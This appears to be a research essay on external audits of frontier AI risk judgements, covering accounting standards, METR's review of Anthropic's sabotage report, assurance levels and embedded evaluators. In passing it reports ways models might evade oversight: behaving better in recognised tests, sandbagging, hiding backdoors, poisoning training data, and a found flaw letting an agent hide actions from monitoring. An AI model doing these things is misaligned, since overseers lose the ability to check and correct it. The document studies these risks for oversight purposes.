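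Accountants have a similar problem with banks and insurers, where an auditor's range for a figure can be several times larger than an error that would matter to investors. According to AASC's text of ISA 540, the auditor may still judge such a range appropriate, but clear disclosure of the uncertainty in the accounts then becomes more important. An AI company could likewise report its range and where the threshold lies within it. Accounting rules also exclude some very uncertain figures from the accounts. Regulators could similarly forbid a company to announce that a model is below a threshold when nobody can reasonably estimate where the model is.

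An independent estimate is the most informative of the three routes and probably the hardest to carry out. The auditor may have to hire people who trained at the same companies and share the same assumptions. She can also lose her independence if she ends up deciding whether the model crosses the threshold, because she has then taken over the company's job and can't credibly audit the decision next year. ISA 540 has a similar warning about auditors who take on management's responsibilities.

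### Facts, process, reasoning and conclusion

An audit of the threshold claim can cover four things. People who hear that an auditor has checked the claim may assume that she confirmed the conclusion, when she may only have checked the facts.

| What the auditor examines | Question about the invented claim | Main evidence | What she can usually say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Did 20 researchers answer, and did the company count their answers correctly? | Original responses and test logs | Yes or no, with little room for doubt |
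| Process | Did the company follow its own policy and treat all respondents alike? | Dated records and interviews | Yes or no for the steps that left a trace |
| Reasoning | Do the answers and test results support an estimate below 50 percent? | Written argument, assumptions, contrary evidence | An expert opinion, with reasons that others can dispute |
| Conclusion | Is the model really below the threshold? | Her own tests and later events | At most, that the claim is reasonable on present evidence |

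Assurance gets weaker from top to bottom because the criteria get looser. A count is either right or wrong. The company's policy provides a standard for the process, though an auditor can't check conversations that nobody recorded. General standards apply to the reasoning, such as not ignoring contrary evidence, but two competent auditors may apply them differently. The only real criterion for the conclusion is what the model can do, and the company needed a judgement because nobody could measure that directly.

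A good result at one stage doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. The company might count its survey answers correctly but have asked the wrong question, or it might break its own procedure and still reach the right answer. An auditor should give a separate opinion on each part rather than a single pass or fail, so that a regulator can see how far down the table the audit reached.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 also concerned facts, process and reasoning. METR corrected the count of answers, objected to the one-sided follow-up, and asked for an explicit argument, which was missing. It could make these criticisms without a rule for deciding what Opus 4.6 was capable of.

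### What an auditor needs from the company

A company can make its judgements much easier to audit by preparing for the audit beforehand. If its experts only discuss the question and announce a verdict, an auditor can confirm that they met but little else.

Writing down the assumptions behind a judgement is probably the most useful preparation for an outside audit. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require AI developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. They name three assumptions that a developer makes when it uses tests to argue that an existing model is not dangerous: that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that no model could do the dangerous task if it failed the test tasks, and that the testers got the model to perform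 as well as it can.

For the invented claim, the second assumption would be that a model that fails the company's coding tests could not do half of the company's research. If the company writes this down, an auditor doesn't have to guess that the company is relying on it, and she can look for a counterexample, such as a model that writes mediocre code but is very good at choosing experiments.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for claims about future models. One is that certain warning signs always appear before a dangerous ability does, and another is that the signs appear early enough for testers to notice them in time. They see no rigorous way to justify either assumption at present. They are more optimistic about tests for misuse than about tests for what a model might do by itself. A developer can give its testers more access than criminals would have, but a model acting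 by itself might deliberately do badly on the tests or find methods that no human would think of.

They would halt AI development if a developer couldn't adequately justify its assumptions. They think nobody can currently justify several of them, so this rule could stop most work on advanced models, and many people would reject it for that reason. But declaring the assumptions is useful even without the halt. A regulator could require the list and decide case by case what to do about a weakly supported assumption, and readers could see which assumptions the developer had failed to defend.

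An auditor's report needs context too, because readers have to decide how far to trust it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for providing it. Auditors would give their justifications, assumptions and limitations, and report six kinds of information: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

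Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025. All gave at least some information about what the evaluators tested and how, but only 12 mentioned their assumptions, 7 gave any information about access, and 3 covered how the evaluators were selected or paid. None covered any of these last three topics comprehensively. Many of the reports came from developers, who may not have seen a need to explain how they chose their own staff. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Practice may have improved since then, but the missing information is what a reader would most need to judge an auditor's independence.

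Companies should also record dissent. If 16 of the 20 researchers think the model is below the threshold and 4 think it is above, the auditor needs the four researchers' reasons, in their own words and with dates, along with the company's reply. The dates help her tell whether someone changed their mind after seeing new evidence or after a talk with their manager. In seismic hazard studies, evaluators give a weight to each defensible view, which shows that a group can keep its disagreements on record and still produce a usable answer. If no dissent is recorded on a hard question, the auditor has reason to ask whether people felt free to disagree.

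Auditors can't rely only on the documents a company gives them, because the company chooses what to write down and what to hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors also be able to interview staff and see meeting notes, decision logs, incident reports and internal risk assessments. A company could protect its secrets by letting auditors read sensitive material only at its offices or on monitored computers. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence might have been unfavourable. This follows established practice in financial auditing. Without such a rule, a company with something to hide would do better by refusing access.

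### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Accountants already distinguish "limited" assurance, where the auditor does less work and promises less, from "reasonable" assurance. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a company's safety and security. The proposal's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
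|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with tests of one system and a little internal information | Abilities that are hard to elicit, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with deeper access to several systems, internal documents and staff | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
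| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and repeat some of the company's tests. The two highest levels aim to catch a company that is lying, and AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify compliance with a treaty between rival countries.

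*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-1 as already achievable, and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and AAL-3 no earlier than 2027. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might be paid to do these audits, so they have a financial interest in the demand for audits. Even so, the paper openly acknowledges that AAL-1 can establish little and that some other industries would not call it an audit.

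The levels mostly measure how well an auditor can rule out mistakes and deception by the company, not how well she can confirm a judgement. The paper's examples of what auditors might conclude concern facts and processes. An auditor at AAL-2 confirms that the company followed its release procedure, and one at AAL-3 confirms that it carried out no large undisclosed training runs. An AAL-4 audit of the invented company could prove that the survey was genuine and that no secret model existed, but still leave open whether the researchers were right.

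Higher audit levels help with the conclusion indirectly. Auditors who have months of access and can examine a model's internals can make a much better estimate of their own, and are more likely to notice a model that underperforms on purpose. But a regulator who wants to know whether the model crosses the threshold should ask both which level the audit reached and which of the four parts of the judgement it covered.

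An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the tools around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore suggests that each conclusion should list the conditions it depends on and expire when they change. One condition for the invented claim might be that the researchers still use the same tools as when they answered the survey.

### Do audits change the work they check?

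In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) argues that political demands for accountability have led people to expect more from audits than audits can deliver. He also thinks that audits impose their own values on organisations, often with unintended harmful effects. In an earlier work that Verma and colleagues quote, he describes auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, organisations reshape their work to fit what auditors are able to check.

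The anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026), in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, describe how auditing affected British universities. Universities had to concentrate on what auditors measured, such as productivity and efficiency savings, which took time from teaching, research and looking after students. Schools, charities and professional bodies also had to produce records and minutes to show that they were ready for inspection. This is testimony from two critics, not a measurement of how much teaching suffered.

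The same thing could easily happen in AI safety. Auditors give their firmest opinions on facts and process, so they might spend most of their time on those, and the public would hear only that someone had audited the model. The inspection results for accounting estimates fit this worry, since auditors fell short most often when they had to challenge assumptions. The company might also replace an argument among its best researchers with a form that is easier to file, or choose a threshold because it is easy to document rather than because it marks a real danger. A requirement to record dissent could also reduce it, because researchers who know that an outsider will read the minutes might stop voicing their doubts in meetings.

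Power's own later work contains the best reply. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he acknowledges the criticism that his original theory lacked a mechanism to explain how these effects persist, and points to the model in his *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021). In that model, people who regularly produce an audit trail become disposed to keep producing it, which helps explain why auditing spreads. But Power also concludes that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting" and may even support an organisation's values.

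If keeping records shapes what people do, it matters which records they have to keep. A researcher who has to tick a box to confirm that she considered the risks will get used to ticking it, whereas one who has to write down what would change her mind may get used to thinking about it, and might do so even when no auditor is coming. Written reasons take longer to write and check than tick-boxes, so auditors and companies would both be tempted to go back to tick-boxes. Power's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often record-keeping leads to the habit of thinking.

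The value of an audit also depends on what would happen without it. University teachers could reasonably say that they had managed well without auditors because they cared about their students, but an AI company deciding whether its own model needs expensive safeguards has an obvious interest in concluding that it doesn't. Even a distorted audit could be an improvement if it stops the company from choosing the most favourable end of every range.

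Auditors can also check for the distortion that Power describes by surveying the same researchers anonymously and comparing the results with the official record. If 30 percent of the researchers privately think the model crosses the threshold but the minutes show 5 percent, people are writing the minutes for the auditors. Auditors could also choose which decisions to examine only after the company has made them, so that its staff can't save their careful reasoning for the decisions they expect auditors to read.

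## What have external audits of judgement shown so far?

External assessors of AI systems have had very different amounts of room for judgement. New York City asks auditors of hiring software to calculate a ratio. The European Union asks auditors of large online platforms to judge whether the platforms have properly assessed their own risks. METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about how dangerous its models are, although no law required either organisation to take part.

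### A ratio in New York

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and compares each group with the most successful one:

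impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women. The selection rates are 30 and 24 percent, so the ratio for women is 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Two auditors with the same data should get the same answer.

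Local Law 144 doesn't set an acceptable ratio. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination, but an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the law's rules. Other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio also doesn't cover age or disability, or show whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

An auditor can also pool data from several employers, which may hide large differences between the sexes at each one. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one company, and 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. At each company, the selection rate for the less successful sex is half the rate for the other, a ratio of 0.5. In the pooled data, the tool selects 75 of 200 people of each sex, so the ratio is 1.

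For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or strongly influence a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with bad results also had an incentive to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

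Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of New York City's bias audits of hiring tools. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped to build or use the tool or has a financial interest in it, but nobody licenses auditors or tests their skill.

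Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law had standardised the formula, which was the easiest part of the assessment, but people still disagreed about whom the law covered and whether they had obeyed it.

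### Auditing risk assessments in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act takes almost the opposite approach. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their own "systemic risks" every year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and children, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. An independent auditor checks each year whether each company has met these and other obligations, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

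The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The law requires auditors to have expertise in risk management, technical competence and no conflicts of interest, but it doesn't create a licence for them. Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, which was published in late 2024.

The auditors' main difficulty was the lack of agreed criteria. Nobody has established what counts as a reasonable measure against election misinformation, so auditors often relied on the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks. If a platform defines "timely" as reviewing 90 percent of complaints within a week, an auditor can confirm that it reviewed 93 percent and give a positive opinion, even if nobody independent has asked whether a week is soon enough. Accountants who audit an estimate can at least apply rules that the company did not write.

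The first auditors gave some negative opinions on individual obligations, so the exercise was not a formality. But a negative opinion is much easier to justify when a platform has failed to publish a required document than when it has underestimated a risk. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditing firms could weaken the law because they prefer standard procedures and work to tight deadlines. A better test of the system would be to have two firms separately audit the same platform's risk assessment and compare their opinions.

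### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work for Anthropic comes closest to an audit of expert judgement. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covers eight ways this could happen, such as hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or influencing decisions inside a government. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

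According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages removed from the public version, and a draft of a critical review by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR checked whether the five removals were justified and found that publishing the passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

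METR graded the information, the reasoning and its own agreement separately. In the March version of its review, it agreed with ten of the 15 claims it graded, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. But it found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of the 15, including the main conclusion, which it nevertheless accepted.

METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought the model might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a small staff survey, and its report made few falsifiable predictions about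 long tasks.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents by the time of the review, and it said it would have been less confident otherwise. It was reasonable to consider this evidence, but it had little to do with Anthropic's argument, and nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would probably overestimate how strong METR found the argument.

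METR also noted that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its claims about the model's goals. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it seems more serious. If a company doesn't say in advance what would change its mind, it can describe almost any new failure as compatible with low risk, and an auditor will struggle to object.

METR's assessment also changed between its reviews of two versions of the report, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. In the earlier review, METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic's case for expecting good goals. It objected that the case was mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although bad goals could also come from other stages of training. In the later review, METR dropped the objection and agreed, presumably because Anthropic had improved its argument.

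METR changed some of its judgements after private correspondence with Anthropic. It dropped one complaint after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Anthropic also admitted that a test of the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Both reactions are reasonable, but an auditor who saw only the corrected score would miss the second concern.

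Private answers from a developer can make a review more accurate but harder for others to check. METR said it found Anthropic's explanations satisfactory, but readers don't know what some of them were.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February Risk Report, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. This is good evidence that METR did not simply approve whatever Anthropic sent, though it does not mean that the risk was high.

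It is harder to say whether METR's own judgements were right because, as with most audits of catastrophic risk, there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Another group could review the same report with the same access, which would at least show whether two competent reviewers find the same weaknesses.

### Ratings from published documents

Outsiders can still rate what a company publishes without access to the company itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

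The criteria behind these low scores describe an ideal rather than normal practice in a young industry, so it is more useful to compare the scores with what developers already do. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, where companies can copy established practice from other industries. Developers did particularly badly at defining how much risk they would accept. All twelve scored below 25 percent on this, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining them.

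The scores themselves depend heavily on judgement. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a policy addresses a criterion "partially" (25 percent) or "moderately" (50 percent). If all the criteria had equal weight and a stricter reader gave 25 percent instead of 50 on a quarter of them, the total would fall by about 6 percentage points. That is more than the 5-point gap between Meta, which came fourth with 21 percent, and NVIDIA and xAI, which tied for eighth with 16.

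Other raters have reached quite different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and the website AI Lab Watch gave it 5, though both gave Google DeepMind 20. One reason for the difference is that AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do outside their written policies. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a company can find the exact judgement it disputes. They also disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

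A rating like this measures what a company promises, not whether the promises are good or the company keeps them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had promised to share evaluation results. A company could also score well for defining a threshold that is far too high. Policies also go out of date quickly, and Anthropic has replaced the one that earned 34 percent.

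California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This may soon give vague promises a legal advantage, because "we may consider pausing" is much harder to violate than "we will pause". Public ratings create the opposite incentive, because Stelling and colleagues give lower scores for discretionary language.

### How often are auditors independent?

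Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, found that most of the AI audits they reviewed had no external, independent auditor. They began with 4,259 documents and kept 58 about auditing how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system works with its surroundings. More than half of the 58 did not specify an auditor's role, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification.

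The review doesn't show that most AI audits lack an independent auditor, because it covers a fairly narrow type of audit, its searches ended in November 2024, and about two thirds of the documents only proposed an audit method. In many cases, then, researchers designed an audit without requiring an independent auditor. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits are closer to ordinary evaluations.

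There can be good reasons to involve insiders. In one hospital audit that the review describes, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed. An outsider without their knowledge might have understood little of what went wrong. Davis and colleagues suggest that audits also rely on insiders partly because developers and managers control the data and models an auditor needs. They argue that trade secrets don't justify withholding access, because medical device regulators get full access to the systems they audit.

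### What the new rules ask for

Legislators have started to require or encourage external assessment of advanced AI. The American entries below are based mainly on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of state and federal measures, and some classifications in the third column are debatable.

| Rule | What it does | Test result or judgement? | Who qualifies the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories get external evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions | Both | The developer, using criteria in the Code |
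| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers need yearly audits from 2028 | Mostly judgement | No named authority |
| California SB 813 | The state designates verification organisations, but nobody has to use one | Neither, since it covers only the assessor | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Neither | Government Operations Agency keeps the register |
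| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state selects up to five verification organisations for a pilot | Depends on the standards the state sets | Department of Consumer Protection |
| White House accord | Companies voluntarily work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | The company |

Developers can sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The outsiders need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This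 second exception is realistic, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule.

Illinois requires audits of how developers assess catastrophic risks, but it requires only that auditors be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer, so a developer could choose a weak one. California will check whether verification organisations have expertise, independence and documented methods, but SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one, so even an excellent organisation could have no clients.

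Connecticut instead offers companies an incentive by letting a company whose system passes verification use the result as evidence if someone sues it. This could attract more companies than a purely voluntary scheme, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. The state limits this by choosing the verifiers and setting the standards.

Two federal proposals would require audits by licensed auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has a similar scheme, but would protect auditors from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade more organisations to become auditors, since a single mistaken judgement about a catastrophe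 could otherwise bankrupt them, but it would also reduce the legal risk for careless auditors.

Anthropic has proposed its own bill, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, and be serious enough to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. No test can show that a model is about to kill 50 people, so even with these numerical thresholds an evaluator would have to judge both the likelihood and the size of the harm.

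The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is the least demanding of these measures. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It lets them choose the partner and decide what to ask.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. These evaluators could observe how staff train a model and make decisions, instead of receiving a finished report.

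In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and the safety non-profit Redwood Research each had one researcher examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

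Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, was more controversial. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accountants' rules reflect the same concern, since an auditor who might lose a larger contract has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

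In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security companies. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Neither was involved, but Krell's objection is plausible. A small team could still check a few important claims thoroughly, but its report would need to say what it did not examine.

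The most heated dispute has been about what evaluators may publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in its talks with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

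The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who learns how one laboratory trains its models might later work with a rival. Measures under discussion included having staff watch evaluators work and stopping embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But facts about a model's training are often both commercially valuable and relevant to its safety. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that an automated check for whether training tasks reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. METR published this figure, which helps readers judge how thorough the check was, but a company with stricter control over publication could have called it confidential.

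The terms have varied a lot from one review to the next:

| Review | Access | What the evaluators could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, February and March 2026 | Full report, a draft internal review, answers to questions | A detailed review that also assessed the removed passages |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Code, documentation and some staff, under escort | A broad summary of a 61-page report, without the right to disclose redactions independently |
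| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports that can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Because the claims are fixed beforehand, readers will be able to see whether Apollo assessed each one.

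OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This should discourage OpenAI from refusing, although readers still won't know what the employees said. The blogger welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised.

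Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less, and a written right of access cannot fully make up for that.

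### Expertise, access and pay

Kalkar and colleagues argued in November 2026 that laws on verification organisations have moved ahead of the institutions these organisations need. Several of the researchers work for groups that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so they may benefit if the field grows, but the problems they describe are real.

Kalkar and colleagues think that there are few qualified evaluators and that these evaluators have close social and professional ties to AI companies. Disclosure and recusal can deal with an evaluator who owns shares in a company, but nobody has a good way to identify one who is too sympathetic or too hostile to it. They recommend approving each organisation only for particular kinds of work, so that one qualified to assess a classroom tutor could not automatically assess hacking ability. They would also require proficiency tests for evaluators.

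A skilled evaluator can still use a bad method. Kalkar and colleagues want separate research bodies to establish what each method can show, and evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for a question. An honest evaluator would have to say this about many judgements of catastrophic risk.

Another problem is that companies usually choose and pay their own assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take risky securities to another rating agency if the first would not give them the top rating. A company could get a dangerous AI model approved in the same way, even if the auditors were unbiased. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving the model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can try all three and publish only the best result has about a 49 percent chance of getting an approval (1 − 0.8³).

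Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluator. American companies already pay fees to support the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of new medicines. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for an overseer that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and for rules that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A common fund would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but AI companies would still have every reason to try to influence who is chosen as administrator.

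Even a well-paid, independent expert can't assess an AI system without the relevant information. The developer has the information about how a model was built, but information about its use often belongs to another organisation, if anyone collects it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data about its own automated system, and failed to give state auditors complete and timely information. They propose that evaluators write down what they need before they begin, and that an arbitrator could make a binding decision if the company refused to provide it. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a comparable procedure for researchers, who must show that the data they request are necessary and proportionate. Platforms can propose alternatives.

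They would also let an evaluator conclude that there is not enough evidence to decide. A regulator would then have to say whether the company may release its model anyway. If it may, it has little reason to provide better evidence, but if it may not, an evaluator who is short of time or skill could block a safe model by failing to reach a view.
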